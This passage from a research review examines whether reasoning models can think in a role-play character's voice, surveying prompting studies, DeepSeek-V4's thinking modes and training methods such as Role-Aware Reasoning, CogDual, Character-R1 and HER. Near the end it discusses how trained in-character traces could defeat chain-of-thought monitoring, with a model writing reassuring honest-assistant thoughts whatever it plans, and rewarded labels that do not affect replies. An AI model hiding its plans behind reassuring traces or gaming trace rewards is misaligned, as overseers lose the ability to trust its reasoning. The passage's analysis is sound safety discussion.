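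Thinking helped more with established characters than with invented ones in seven of the eight comparisons. For Qwen3-8B in English, it raised the score for established characters from 13.46 to 17.04 and lowered the score for invented ones from 13.42 to 10.52. Wu and colleagues infer that reasoning relies more on what a model learned about a character in training than on the prompt. If they are right, thinking would help less with a private individual described only in the prompt than with Sherlock Holmes.

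These results contradict the broad conclusion that reasoning models are unsuited to role-play. The cautious claim in Feng and colleagues' title, that reasoning doesn't necessarily help, has held up. Both studies that switched thinking on and off in role-play date from late 2025, and no one seems to have published a similar comparison on CoSER with 2026 models. The closest is *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, from June 2026, which prompted two older models, neither trained to reason, to reason in ways designed for role-play. Both models improved on CoSER, but Qwen2.5-14B's score on another benchmark, CharacterBench, fell from 3.77 to 3.68 or 3.63, depending on the prompt. The paper cites attention diversion and style drift as known problems but doesn't test for them.

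These later studies have not repeated the motive questions either, so the large losses on CroSS-MR remain unexplained. Like Feng and colleagues, they scored only the replies.

Some newer benchmarks do score reasoning. *Guess What I am Thinking* (2025) tests how well models can write a character's inner thoughts. *ArcANE* (2026) puts a character from a novel in a situation at a particular point in the story, and has a judge model score both the action and the accompanying reasoning. The judge breaks the reasoning into its trigger, the character's appraisal of the situation, the goal and the strategy, then compares each part with a reference thought. Under this method, a trace that ignored Dr Adler's rule about second laboratories should lose points even if the reply used her catchphrase. Because the judge compares the content of the reasoning and not its voice, a trace could still get full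 marks if it described her rule in the third person.

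## Can a prompt make a model reason in character?

A user who wants Dr Adler's judgment, and not only her phrases, could tell the model to think as Dr Adler. This works only if the model follows instructions about its trace. Researchers have mostly tested that with format rules, such as writing in capitals, because a program can check whether the model followed them.

### Format rules in the trace

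*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 300 questions in mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning. The prompt for each question included one of six rules for how the model should format its reasoning, and a program checked whether the trace complied. The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from R1, Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air and a thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3.

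On average, the models followed the rule in 15.6 percent of traces. Kwon and colleagues then asked the same models to set out their reasoning in the answer and apply the rule there, and compliance rose to 57.3 percent. Qwen3 had the highest compliance in the answer, 78.7 percent, but only 25.0 percent in the trace. So the models can write reasoning that obeys a rule, but they mostly fail to do so in the trace. This may be partly because a model has already solved the problem by the time it writes its answer, and only has to write up the solution.

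Even 15.6 percent overstates how much the instructions achieved, because a model can satisfy some of the rules by accident.

| Rule for the trace | Questions | Expected score if the model ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Use only a given language | 52 | 27% |
| Stay under a word limit | 53 | 20% or less |
| End with a given disclaimer | 49 | 0% |
| Use JSON, a data format | 47 | 0% |
| Write only in capitals | 43 | 0% |
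| Use no commas | 56 | Close to 0% |

Fourteen of the 52 language questions ask for English, which these models normally use. Without any instruction, gpt-oss-120B stays under the word limit in a fifth of its traces, and the other models usually write longer traces. A model that ignored all six rules would therefore still comply on about 25 of the 300 questions, or 8 percent, compared with gpt-oss-20B's score of 11 percent.

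The models followed the language rule best. All six scored above 27 percent on it, though the weakest can't have scored much higher than a model that always reasoned in English, and R1 had a perfect score. All six scored zero on capitals and JSON. R1's training may explain the difference. DeepSeek had rewarded R1 for keeping its trace in the target language, and describes no reward for capitals or JSON. One model on 52 questions is thin evidence, but DeepSeek's later role-play modes fit the same explanation.

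In a typical failure reported by Kwon and colleagues, R1 was told to reason in fewer than five words and began, "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words." That sentence restates the instruction while breaking it. In a role-play, the equivalent would be for the model to write that the user wants Dr Adler's own thoughts, then discuss her in the third person.

Better prompting helped little in tests by Kwon and colleagues. They suspected that a model might fail to identify which part of its output counts as reasoning, so they named the tags around the trace in the prompt. This made no significant difference for the three models they tried. Telling a model that it had broken the rule and letting it try again raised compliance by about 17 percentage points on average, but no model reached 45 percent. Much of the gain came from meeting the word limit, since the second traces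 were often shorter anyway.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, did more. Kwon and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-20B's own traces to obey the rules and trained the model on 238 of them. Its overall compliance rose from 11 to 27 percent. Compliance with the capitals rule rose from zero to 35 percent, but compliance with the JSON rule reached only 9 percent. Training on another 715 examples raised overall compliance to 44 percent, but the model then answered 68 percent of questions correctly, down from 77 percent before any fine-tuning.

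### From format to persona

A model can follow an instruction closely in its reply while ignoring it in its trace. This gap is the result most likely to carry over to personas.

The effect of difficulty might carry over to personas too. All six models followed the rules less often on the sets of questions they found harder. The average correlation between compliance and accuracy was 0.78, but there are only five sets of questions per model, and for R1 the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.10 once Kwon and colleagues controlled for trace length. If the effect does carry over, the prompt will have the least influence on hard questions, where people would most like to know how a particular person would reason.

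In other respects a format rule is a poor stand-in for a persona. A single comma can make a thousand-word trace fail the checker, whereas Dr Adler's caution can shape part of a trace. Capitals are also irrelevant to solving an equation, while the character's viewpoint is part of the task in role-play. And training data presumably includes a great many novels with inner monologue and very little algebra in capitals. These differences suggest that a model might reason as Dr Adler more easily than it reasons in capitals.

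But an ordinary persona prompt is less demanding than the instructions Kwon and colleagues used. It tells the model that it is Dr Adler and usually doesn't mention the trace, so a model that plans her lines without reasoning as her is still following the prompt. We also don't know how models respond to instructions about the tone of a trace. Kwon and colleagues left those for later work because they have no clear right answer.

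Even if a model obeyed an instruction to reason in Dr Adler's voice, it might not judge as she would. It could reach its usual verdict in her first person, just as it can reach the same verdict in Spanish as in English. An instruction about content might do more to reproduce her judgment than one about voice. For example, the user could ask the model to list the tests Dr Adler applies to a new finding and then apply them, all of which it could do in its default voice. How well models follow rules about commas and capitals tells us little about how well they would follow such an instruction.

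### Newer models

The low scores persisted into early 2026. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) tested 13 reasoning models on more than 14,000 tasks, each a problem with an instruction about the trace. One asked the model to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the instructions 2.7 percent of the time in its traces and 61.9 percent of the time in its answers. According to OpenAI, which took part in the study, compliance in the trace ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 percent among frontier models at the time. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding wasn't the cause.

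Larger models complied somewhat more often. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both lowered compliance. In one small model, OLMo-3-7B, compliance fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics. We might expect this from training that rewards the right answer but not obedience in the trace. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers offered the hypothesis that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had complied more than later Claude models because Anthropic's training had acted on its traces.

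Chen, McCarthy and colleagues also used a program to search for prompts that would make models follow instructions. It found some that worked better on the instructions it was given, but the gains transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction. A prompt that makes a model avoid a word may therefore not make it think as a chemist.

At least two models released since then do much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on the question-answering part of the same test, GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 percent of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI compares traces of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that the other model, GLM-5.2, followed instructions about its trace half the time,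 and 64.4 percent of the time when its context also held an example of a compliant trace. With instructions alone, two smaller open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, complied only 7.8 and 2.9 percent of the time.

The two smaller models start to go wrong at the first word, because they open almost every trace with "Okay" whatever the instruction. An instruction makes a compliant opening more likely, but the probability starts so low that the models still hardly ever write one. Van Deventer and colleagues also found that once a trace has opened compliantly, the model can often continue that way, at least for rules that add something or change the style.

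They didn't test personas, but a habitual opening could matter even more in role-play. If a trace begins "Okay, the user wants me to reply as Dr Adler", the model starts its reasoning outside the character, and the rest would more naturally be about her than from her viewpoint.

One of the eight rules in their study, to avoid first-person expressions, concerns voice. But results on that rule don't measure how well a model would reason in character, because an "I" may be the character's or the model's. Across the study's 12 models, those that were good at adding things or changing style tended to be slightly worse at leaving things out. In-character reasoning requires both, since the model has to take on Dr Adler's voice and stop mentioning the user who asked for her, so its results may be uneven.

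### DeepSeek-V4's thinking modes

DeepSeek trained its V4 models to respond to instructions about whose voice the reasoning trace should use in a role-play. DeepSeek's Deli Chen described these instructions in a guide on GitHub, under the name victorchen96. Tabbit's *DeepSeek V4 — 20260424 Version Roleplay* (2026) gives the text in English.

| Mode | What the user adds | What the trace should contain |
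|---|---|---|
| Default | Nothing | Whatever style the model chooses for the complexity of the scene |
| Character immersion | A "Role Immersion Requirement" | The character's inner monologue in the first person, with thoughts in parentheses |
| Pure analysis | A "Thinking Mode Requirement" | Analysis of the plot and a plan for the reply, with no inner monologue |

The user pastes the instruction at the end of the first message. The instruction also applies to later replies, because the model receives the whole conversation each time. To change modes, the user starts a new conversation. The modes work in the V4 models' API and in Expert Mode in DeepSeek's app and website, but not in the website's Quick Mode.

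Deli Chen recommends putting the instruction at the end of the first user message because DeepSeek put it there during training, and says it works most reliably in that position. Many developers would expect it to go in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. The exact position should matter less if V4 were responding only to the instruction's meaning, so the instruction seems to work partly as a learned cue. Rephrasing or moving it might weaken the effect.

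Even in the right place, the instruction only makes the chosen style more likely. Deli Chen advises users to try again if it fails, but gives no success rate. SourcePulse's *deepseek_v4_rolepaly_instruct*, a summary of the GitHub page, lists the lack of any guarantee among the limitations. The chance of at least one failure would grow with the length of the conversation. If the instruction worked in 90 percent of replies (an invented figure) and each reply were independent, the chance that all ten traces in a ten-reply conversation were in character would be about 35 percent.

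The guide includes two sample traces, labeled as examples and "not real output". In both, the user greets a tsundere, a stock character from Japanese comics who hides affection behind coldness. In the immersion sample, her heart races and she decides to pretend not to care. The analysis sample includes her character type, a plan for her to act aloof while her body language reveals her feelings, and a length for the reply.

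She acts aloof in both. Even if V4 had written these traces, they would show that the instruction had changed the voice but not the decision. The full wording of the immersion instruction raises a similar doubt, because it tells the model to use the inner monologue to "analyze the plot and plan the reply". Dr Adler doesn't know that she is in a plot, so a trace that follows the instruction would have her voice and some of an author's concerns. It would fall somewhere between in-character reasoning and reasoning about the character.

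Deli Chen also claims that the mode affects the reply. Chen says the instruction acts only on the thinking, but the thinking then shapes the reply, so replies feel more emotional with immersion and are steadier in structure with pure analysis. The guide gives no measurements for this. The claim is plausible, but the instruction is still in the context when the model writes its reply, so its text about a character's secret feelings could make the reply more emotional directly, even if the trace had no influence.

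The guide does not compare the verdicts V4 reaches in the two modes. Someone could do this by giving V4 the same character and the same decision many times in each mode. If Dr Adler recommended waiting equally often in both, the voice of the trace would have little effect on her judgment.

### Prompts with and without training behind them

V4's modes and R1's perfect score on languages both suggest that prompts change the trace mainly where training has prepared the model for them. DeepSeek seems to use fixed text to control V4's reasoning effort as well. According to a copy of the model's format notes on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, choosing maximum effort inserts, ahead of the system prompt, a fixed passage telling the model to think as thoroughly as it can.

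The guide also describes an untrained alternative, which it calls a "lucky draw". The user tells the model which word to open its thinking with, hoping to get a different kind of trace, such as the kind the model writes for creative work. Deli Chen warns that DeepSeek didn't train these patterns for role-play, so the results depend on luck. The method relies on the first words of a trace having a large influence on the rest, an effect that Van Deventer and colleagues measured months later.

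GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.2 are exceptions to the pattern. They follow many format rules in their traces, and nobody has shown that their developers trained them on such rules. Tang and colleagues also used system prompts to get a reasoning model to write logical traces for some scenes and vivid ones for others. These traces served as training examples alongside Role Identity Activation, their method for keeping a model aware of its character. The prompts had to work at least some of the time, which is a much easier requirement than a user's because researchers collecting examples can discard the failures.

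A user whose model has no trained mode could also ask for the character's reasoning in the answer, where models follow instructions better. The in-character prompt in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* has the model read the scene and write a separate block before replying. In this block, the model works out the character's emotional reaction and how much of it to show, then picks a short-term aim the character would naturally pursue, even an impulsive or unwise one. With this prompt, Llama-3.3-70B's scores rose by 5.2 percent on CoSER and 4.2 percent on CharacterBench.

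Llama-3.3-70B doesn't produce a separate reasoning trace, so nothing comes before that block. A reasoning model would write a trace first, and could reach its answer there before writing any inner monologue for Dr Adler. Turning thinking off, where the model allows it, would remove that risk, but the reply would lose whatever the trace adds to its quality.

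## Can a model be trained to reason in character?

A prompt changes a trace most reliably when training has prepared the model for it, so several groups have tried training models for role-play. Feng and colleagues, who found that reasoning often made role-play worse, suggested teaching models to consider the character's traits and perspective in their chain of thought, or training them with role-play rewards that they can't earn through shortcuts. Researchers have since tried both approaches, and they disagree about whether the trace should be in the character's voice.

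### Role-Aware Reasoning

Tang and colleagues released Role-Aware Reasoning as a preprint in June 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS that year. The method trains Llama-3-8B, a small model that doesn't produce a reasoning trace by default, to write one before it replies in character. One stage of training targets attention diversion, in which the model forgets its role, and the other targets style drift, in which its reasoning becomes formal.

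The first stage, Role Identity Activation, uses a larger reasoning model as a teacher. The preprint calls this model Qwen2-32B but cites the announcement of QwQ-32B, so the teacher was probably QwQ-32B. The tasks come from RoleBench-Train, a set of 137,920 role-play samples for 95 English-speaking characters from films and television. For each task, the teacher gets a first-person template that opens with "I am" and the character's name and profile, then repeats what the other person has just said. The teacher continues with how the character feels, what their experience and stance suggest, what they want, and what they plan to say.

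Llama-3-8B, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's output by minimising

L₁ = −E[ log π(y | x) ]

where x is the original role-play task, y is the teacher's trace and answer together, and π(y | x) is the probability that the student gives to y. The teacher had the template in its context when it wrote y, but the student sees only x. The student therefore learns to think as the character without an instruction to do so, which would suit a user with an ordinary persona prompt.

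For Dr Adler, the template's line about experience and stance could easily bring her rule about second laboratories into the trace. But this stage doesn't check whether the teacher portrays her accurately. If the teacher's traces show a cautious chemist accepting one laboratory's result when the controls are good, the student learns to accept it too, writing in the first person as Dr Adler.

The second stage, Reasoning Style Optimization, divides scenes into those that call for logical analysis and those that call for vivid interaction. The teacher writes one output for each scene under a prompt for factual thinking and another under a prompt for thinking from the character's knowledge. The output whose style suits the scene becomes the preferred example y⁺, and the other becomes the rejected example y⁻. The preprint gives the loss as

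L₂ = −E[ log σ( π(y⁺ | x) − π(y⁻ | x) ) ]

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Training with this formula as printed would barely change the model. If every token in a 200-token output has a probability of 0.5, the whole output's probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. The difference between two such numbers is practically zero, and since σ(0) = 0.5, the loss stays at −log 0.5, or about 0.69, whichever output is more probable. Methods that train on pairs of outputs normally subtract log-probabilities instead. If those are −140 and −142, the difference is 2 and the loss falls to about 0.13.

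The missing logarithms are probably a mistake in the formula, not in the experiment. Tang and colleagues also tested a version that went straight from plain fine-tuning to the second stage. It scored 3.49 on the benchmark CharacterBench, compared with 3.19 for plain fine-tuning alone. The score could hardly have risen that much if the second stage had left the model unchanged.

The two style prompts overlap, despite their names. The prompt for logical scenes lists both "vivid and imaginative" and "rigorous and logical" as possible styles, and both prompts ask for language that fits the character's profile. A rejected trace can therefore be fully in character. This stage teaches the model which style of thinking suits which scene, and a character's values could be the same in either style.

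### How much of the gain comes from the character

CharacterBench uses a judge model to score replies on 13 measures, including memory, factual accuracy and consistency of behaviour. These are the average scores for Llama-3-8B.

| Training and thinking | Average |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, no trace | 3.19 |
| Generic reasoning learned from the teacher | 3.57 |
| The same model, thinking suppressed | 3.49 |
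| The same model, forced to think for longer | 3.05 |
| Role Identity Activation only | 3.60 |
| Both stages of Role-Aware Reasoning | 3.69 |

Training on generic reasoning from the same kind of teacher accounts for 0.38 of the total gain of 0.50. Most of that gain remains when the model skips its reasoning trace, probably because the student learned to imitate the larger model's answers as well as its reasoning. Role-awareness adds the other 0.12. The stage that puts the trace in the character's first person adds only 0.03 by itself, which is too little to support a strong conclusion.

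Removing Role Identity Activation from the full method lowers the score by 0.20, but this drop may overstate the stage's importance. According to the preprint, the version without it started from fine-tuning on the original data, so it also lost the general benefit of learning from the teacher's outputs in the first stage.

Tang and colleagues forced longer thinking by replacing the marker that ends the trace with a word such as "wait". The score for remembering earlier conversation fell from 3.81 to 2.59. Qin, Zhang and colleagues, who tested on SocialBench, also found in *R-CHAR* that concise thinking could do better than elaborate reasoning. But when Tang and colleagues forced longer thinking on SocialBench, the average rose slightly, from 61.1 to 61.5. The damage from long traces seems to depend on what the test measures.

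Role-Aware Reasoning did better on SocialBench than on CharacterBench. It scored 65.4 on SocialBench, compared with 61.1 for generic reasoning. The gain comes entirely from three subtests on how characters behave in groups, and the other six together show a small loss. The largest rise, from 45.5 to 68.5, is on negative social preferences, where a model that reasons like a helpful assistant might well be too cooperative. That rise is better evidence about judgment than a higher style score would be. Longer generic thinking also raised the negative-preferences score, to 57.2, so some of the improvement may come from thinking more rather than from thinking as the character.

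The preprint lists the same 13 CharacterBench scores, to two decimal places, for plain fine-tuning and for Neeko, an earlier role-play method. Their SocialBench scores differ, so someone probably copied the wrong row, and that comparison is unusable.

*Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retested Role-Aware Reasoning on two other models and included the models without any role-play training as a baseline, which the first study lacked.

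| CharacterBench average | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No role-play training | 3.726 | 3.681 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 3.589 | 3.713 |
| Role-Aware Reasoning | 3.737 | 3.701 |

The gain over the untrained model is only 0.01 or 0.02. Plain fine-tuning made Qwen2.5-7B worse, and it may have done the same to Llama-3-8B in the first study. If so, some of the gain from the teacher's outputs only reversed that damage.

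With Role-Aware Reasoning, one measure of whether a character's behaviour fits its personality rose substantially, from 3.233 to 3.977 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.300 to 4.112 for Llama-3.2-3B. A second measure of behaviour, which uses automatically generated conversations, rose for Qwen but fell for Llama. Human-likeness fell for both. The method may therefore make characters act more like themselves but reply less naturally, and averaging all 13 measures would obscure much of that trade-off.

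Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the traces from 1 to 5 for role relevance, meaning how closely the reasoning keeps to the character's settings. Generic reasoning scored 3.54, the method without Role Identity Activation scored 3.61, and the full method scored 3.83. Role Identity Activation therefore seems to make the traces more about the character. But the score doesn't measure whether the reasoning is in the character's voice, so a trace containing "Dr Adler would wait for a second laboratory" could score as high as one containing "I will wait".

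The preprint also overstates the method's results. An appendix claims that Role-Aware Reasoning scores highest on all four qualities of the trace, but its conciseness score, 1.81, is the lowest, and the version without Role Identity Activation scores slightly higher on coherence.

### A reward for making the character's reply more likely

In Role-Aware Reasoning, the student model imitates traces whether or not they lead to what the character would say. *CogDual*, from July 2025, adds a reward based on the character's actual reply in the source story. The researchers first fine-tune a model on traces that analyse the scene and then the character. They then train it on this reward through reinforcement learning, with the group scoring DeepSeek used for R1.

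Their main reward for a trace *t* is

R = [ p(d | x, c, t) / p(d | x, c) ]^(1/n)

where x is the scene, c is the persona, d is the reference reply from the story and n is the number of tokens in d. The ratio shows how much more likely the reference reply becomes once the model has its trace, and the exponent turns this into an average effect per token. If the trace raises the typical probability of a token from 0.20 to 0.25, the reward is 1.25. A trace that makes no difference gets 1, and one that points away from the reference reply gets less.

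This reward could discourage reasoning that ignores the persona. If Dr Adler refuses in the story, a trace that applies her rule should make that refusal more likely, and a trace that concludes "the controls are good, so yes" should make it less likely. The voice of the trace affects the reward only if it helps to predict her reply.

The weakness of this reward is that hints about wording can also raise it. A note to "use the line about rumours" makes her reply more likely even if the model's reasoning doesn't identify why she refused. *CogDual* acknowledges that the reward can push a model to copy the surface of the reference reply, and adds a second reward for a similar meaning. To calculate it, the researchers feed the model's own reply and the reference reply into a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, average its internal representations of each, and measure the angle between the two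 averages.

They tested the method on CoSER, the benchmark of scenes from books, and on two multiple-choice tests, Cross-MR and LifeChoice. Cross-MR covers characters' motives, and reasoning had lowered many models' scores on it in Feng and colleagues' study. In LifeChoice, the model has to pick the decision that the character made in the original story.

| Model and training | CoSER | Cross-MR | LifeChoice |
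|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no added training | 43.85 | 30.15 | 61.10 |
| With generic reasoning traces | 52.20 | 37.75 | 69.54 |
| With *CogDual* fine-tuning | 55.44 | 49.21 | 73.38 |
| With *CogDual* reinforcement learning too | 56.97 | 52.81 | 74.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no added training | 51.41 | 54.16 | 68.58 |
| With generic reasoning traces | 51.48 | 57.19 | 65.43 |
| With *CogDual* fine-tuning | 55.51 | 59.66 | 72.63 |
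| With *CogDual* reinforcement learning too | 56.88 | 60.79 | 74.60 |

The researchers used equal numbers of their own traces and generic ones from GPT-4o, so comparing the second and third rows for each model is a fairly good test of what the traces should be about. On LifeChoice, *CogDual* fine-tuning beat generic reasoning by 3.8 points for Llama and 7.2 for Qwen. These are the most encouraging training results for someone who wants a model to choose as a character would, and the traces don't have to be in the character's own voice.

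The scoring procedure might account for part of the difference. On the multiple-choice tests, a *CogDual* model wrote a free-form reply, and GPT-4o then picked the option closest to it. If the other models chose an option directly, GPT-4o's choices affected only the *CogDual* scores.

The benefit of the reinforcement learning is less certain. Llama-3.1-8B scores 74.15 on LifeChoice in the main results, but what appears to be the same model, with identical CoSER scores, scores 78.77 in the comparison of reward weights. This 4.6-point gap is several times the 0.8 points that reinforcement learning added in the main results.

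Used alone, the reward for the trace raised Llama's average on CoSER from 55.44 to 56.51, while the similarity reward for the reply lowered it to 54.43. A mixture of 70 percent trace reward and 30 percent similarity reward scored highest, at 56.97. But equal weights gave 53.52, lower than either reward alone, so chance differences between training runs may be about as large as the effects of the rewards.

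The researchers also fine-tuned models on traces with parts removed. The model trained to reason only about the character's own memories, feelings, intentions and strategy did best on Cross-MR and LifeChoice. Its CoSER average was 1.3 points below that of the model trained on full traces, presumably because CoSER requires keeping track of other characters over several turns. For predicting a decision, reasoning about what the character remembers and wants seems to help more than describing the surroundings.

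### Labels that a program can check

In *Character-R1*, Tang and colleagues reward the content of a trace differently, by making the model label what it is thinking about. The model chooses which of ten aspects of a character, such as knowledge, worldview, emotion or style, matter in the current scene. It tags each choice inside the trace and describes the relevant fact about the character. A program then gives one reward if the chosen aspect exactly matches a reference label, and another for word overlap between the description and a reference description. A third reward compares the answer's wording with a reference reply.

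Some characters and some types of reward produce much higher scores than others. To stop them from dominating training, the researchers sort characters into seven groups and rescale each reward by its running average and spread within the group.

After training on just 650 samples from CharacterBench, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 3.726 to 3.832 on that benchmark, and Llama-3.2-3B improved from 3.681 to 3.800. Training and testing on the same benchmark may overstate the method's benefit, but both models also improved on SocialBench, which was not used for training. Qwen rose from 0.727 to 0.769 and Llama from 0.633 to 0.645.

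When the researchers removed the rewards for the labels, Qwen's CharacterBench average fell to 3.777, which erased about half of the gain. Factual accuracy fell the most, from 2.688 to 2.419, followed by memory, from 4.444 to 4.225. The two measures of behaviour fell by 0.12 and 0.05. Labelled reasoning therefore seems to help mainly by making the model look up facts about the character before it replies. There is less sign that it changes what the character does.

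Word overlap is a crude measure of a character's reasons, just as it is of her replies. If the reference for Dr Adler is "trusts no result until repeated", then "trusts no result until published" matches four of the five words but gives her a different rule. The researchers mention subtle psychological reasoning as a limitation and suggest that trained judge models could assess it better. The training curves suggest another limitation, because the reward for the labels rises quickly and then levels off. The researchers interpret this as the model adopting the format, which is easier to learn than how a character makes decisions.

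*VeriRole* also uses a reward that a program can verify. Its model must extract definite cues from the context before writing the main reply. For Qwen2.5-32B, the average score rose by 18.9 percent on the RAIDEN benchmark but by only 4.55 percent on CharacterEval. As with *Character-R1*, much of the reasoning may consist of finding the right information.

### A plan outside the character

*HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues against putting the character's thoughts in the trace at all. It argues that role-play needs two kinds of thinking. "System thinking" is a hidden plan, in the model's voice, for how to play the character. "Role thinking" is the character's inner monologue, which appears in the reply alongside speech and action.

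In their training sample for Elizabeth Bennet, the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, the hidden text is reasoning about the character: the reunion with Mr Darcy is tense, and the plan is for her to stay polite and deflect with irony. But her visible thought, "Why does he look at me so?", is part of the answer.

Du and colleagues criticise earlier methods, including Role-Aware Reasoning, for mixing the character's thoughts with the model's own reasoning. A model that thinks only as Elizabeth can't keep track of instructions and facts that she couldn't know. And if her thoughts are hidden in the trace, a judge that reads only the reply can't reward good thoughts. The second problem matters more for entertainment than for emulation, because a person who wants advice from Dr Adler may not care whether her inner monologue is enjoyable.

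To make training examples, a teacher model works backwards from dialogues in novels. It first adds first-person thoughts that explain each line. Then it drafts a plan for the line using only the conversation so far, and rewrites that plan to match what the character actually did next, removing any first-person inner thoughts. The method therefore deliberately trains the model to keep the character's voice out of its trace. Finally, the teacher compares the character's profile with the novel and adds missing facts that the new thoughts depend on.

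A plan rewritten to fit a known outcome shows how someone could justify the character's choice, but may not show how to reach it. The examples do at least lead to the decision in the book, which a teacher working from a profile might never produce.

After fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on these examples, Du and colleagues trained it further with a judge model. The judge compares each new reply with one from the fine-tuned model and scores it +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. It was trained with 51 principles that experts helped refine, and it identifies which principles matter in each scene. Its training used another model's preferences, which agreed with an expert consensus 80.5 percent of the time. The judge isn't given the hidden plan, so the plan affects the score only through the reply.

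cydu24's GitHub page for *HER* gives the scores at each stage.

| Qwen3-32B | CoSER | MiniMax Role-Play Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.86 | 50.76 |
| After fine-tuning | 50.92 | 58.44 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.12 | 65.73 |

Du and colleagues report total gains of 30.26 percent on CoSER and 14.97 percent on a second benchmark, but these figures are differences in points. Relative to the original score, the gain on CoSER is about 132 percent. Nearly all of it comes from fine-tuning on the new examples, which changed the replies and the character profiles as well as the reasoning. Reinforcement learning contributes about half of the gain on the second benchmark. That benchmark was made by MiniMax, a company where several of the researchers work.

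Du and colleagues say their tests show a separate gain from the hidden plan. The total gains can't show how large that separate gain is, because the visible thoughts and the judge also changed.

The CoSER scores for *HER* and *CogDual* aren't comparable. GPT-4o scores 27.69 in one set and 54.76 in the other, so differences in the test set-up or the judge change scores by more than most of the improvements reported for either method. A fairer way to settle the disagreement about voice would be to train two copies of one model on the same decisions, one with first-person traces and the other with third-person traces, and compare their choices on characters neither had seen.

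### What scores the trace

Even a judge model that scores replies well has trouble identifying which words deserve the credit. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* notes that a generic phrase that happens to score well gets the same credit as a phrase only this character would use. The paper combines its psychological reasoning steps with reinforcement learning designed around the role. *CRPO* (2026) also adapts reinforcement learning to role-aware reasoning, with a character-centred version of the group scoring used to train R1.

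The four methods with the clearest accounts of their training treat the trace very differently.

| Method | Trace it teaches | What acts on the trace in training |
|---|---|---|
| Role-Aware Reasoning | First-person thoughts as the character | Imitation of a teacher, then a preference for the style that suits the scene |
| *CogDual* | An analysis of the scene and the character | The model's own probability for the reference reply |
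| *Character-R1* | Labelled facts about the character | A program that compares labels and words |
| *HER* | A plan in the model's voice | Imitation of a teacher, then a judge that sees only the reply |

None of these training signals measures whether a trace takes the character's viewpoint. GPT-4o's score for role relevance in the Role-Aware Reasoning study comes closest, but it was a check after training and didn't separate first-person reasoning from description.

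A better reference exists for some fictional characters. *Guess What I am Thinking* takes scenes from novels, hides what the character was thinking, and compares a model's version with the original text. For a second set of scenes, it uses explanations by literary experts and fans as the reference. Either kind of reference could help show whether a trace contains a character's reasons, though novelists write thoughts for readers and may leave out most of the deliberation. Researchers would have to ask a living person for her reasons, and people don't always report their own reasons accurately.

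### Should developers do this to the Assistant?

This question matters most for the Assistant persona. In the LessWrong post about consistency between reasoning traces and answers, Rauno argues that the Assistant might be more robust if it were the same character in both. A robust character keeps its values in situations unlike any in its training.

If a detached planner decides what to do and the Assistant only supplies the wording, the Assistant's honesty and kindness may come in too late to affect the decision. The persona-blind Dr Adler has the same problem, but here the missing values are the ones developers rely on for safety. Training the Assistant's character into the chain of thought might let those values influence the decision.

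However, a planner can still follow the Assistant's values by considering what an honest assistant ought to do and then doing it, just as a trace in the default voice can apply Dr Adler's rule. This would fit the reply Rauno reports from people at OpenAI, that the character of GPT models is fairly robust anyway, though they were judging their own company's product. The case for training the trace would be stronger if two versions of the same model, one with the Assistant's character in its traces and one without, behaved differently under pressure.

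Training a model to reason in character makes monitoring, the practice of reading traces to catch a model that is planning something harmful, less reliable. Once training rewards traces for how they read, a reassuring trace is weaker evidence that the model's plans are harmless, because a model could learn to write the thoughts of a kind and honest assistant whatever it was about to do. For this reason, Rauno would rather keep the planner's voice.

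The methods for role-play carry different risks. *Character-R1* rewards particular content in the trace, so a model can be rewarded for writing the expected labels even if they don't affect its reply. *CogDual* rewards a trace for changing the probability of a reply, which encourages the model to put useful information there, but that information doesn't have to be easy for a person to read. *HER* doesn't directly reward the plan in its last stage, but the model learned from plans that had already been rewritten with hindsight.

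In-character traces could also confuse a monitor even when the model isn't deceiving anyone. If a model playing a poisoner writes "I must get him to drink it before the others come back" in its trace, a reader can't easily tell whether the intention belongs only to the character. "She would try to get him to drink it" is clearer. Someone who wants Dr Adler's judgment might also prefer a trace that describes her reasons in the third person, because it would be easier to see where the model had mixed in its own opinion of the battery coating.

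## Does the written reasoning decide what the character says?

A trace can stay entirely in Dr Adler's viewpoint and still have no effect on her advice. The model may settle on its answer early, perhaps before it writes any of the trace, so that the rest only explains a choice already made. Or the answer may depend on something that never appears in the trace, such as the persona prompt, which is still in the context when the model replies.

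In several 2026 experiments, researchers cut reasoning traces short, altered their text, or read the model's internal state while it reasoned. None of these experiments involved role-play, so any conclusion about Dr Adler depends on which of the tested tasks her decisions resemble.

### Stopping the trace early

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut finished traces after every sentence. At each cut they inserted the marker that ends the trace, added the opening words of an answer, and let the model complete it. Suppose the answer is C after zero or one sentence, and D after two, three or four. The answer last changed with the second sentence, so the third and fourth made no difference.

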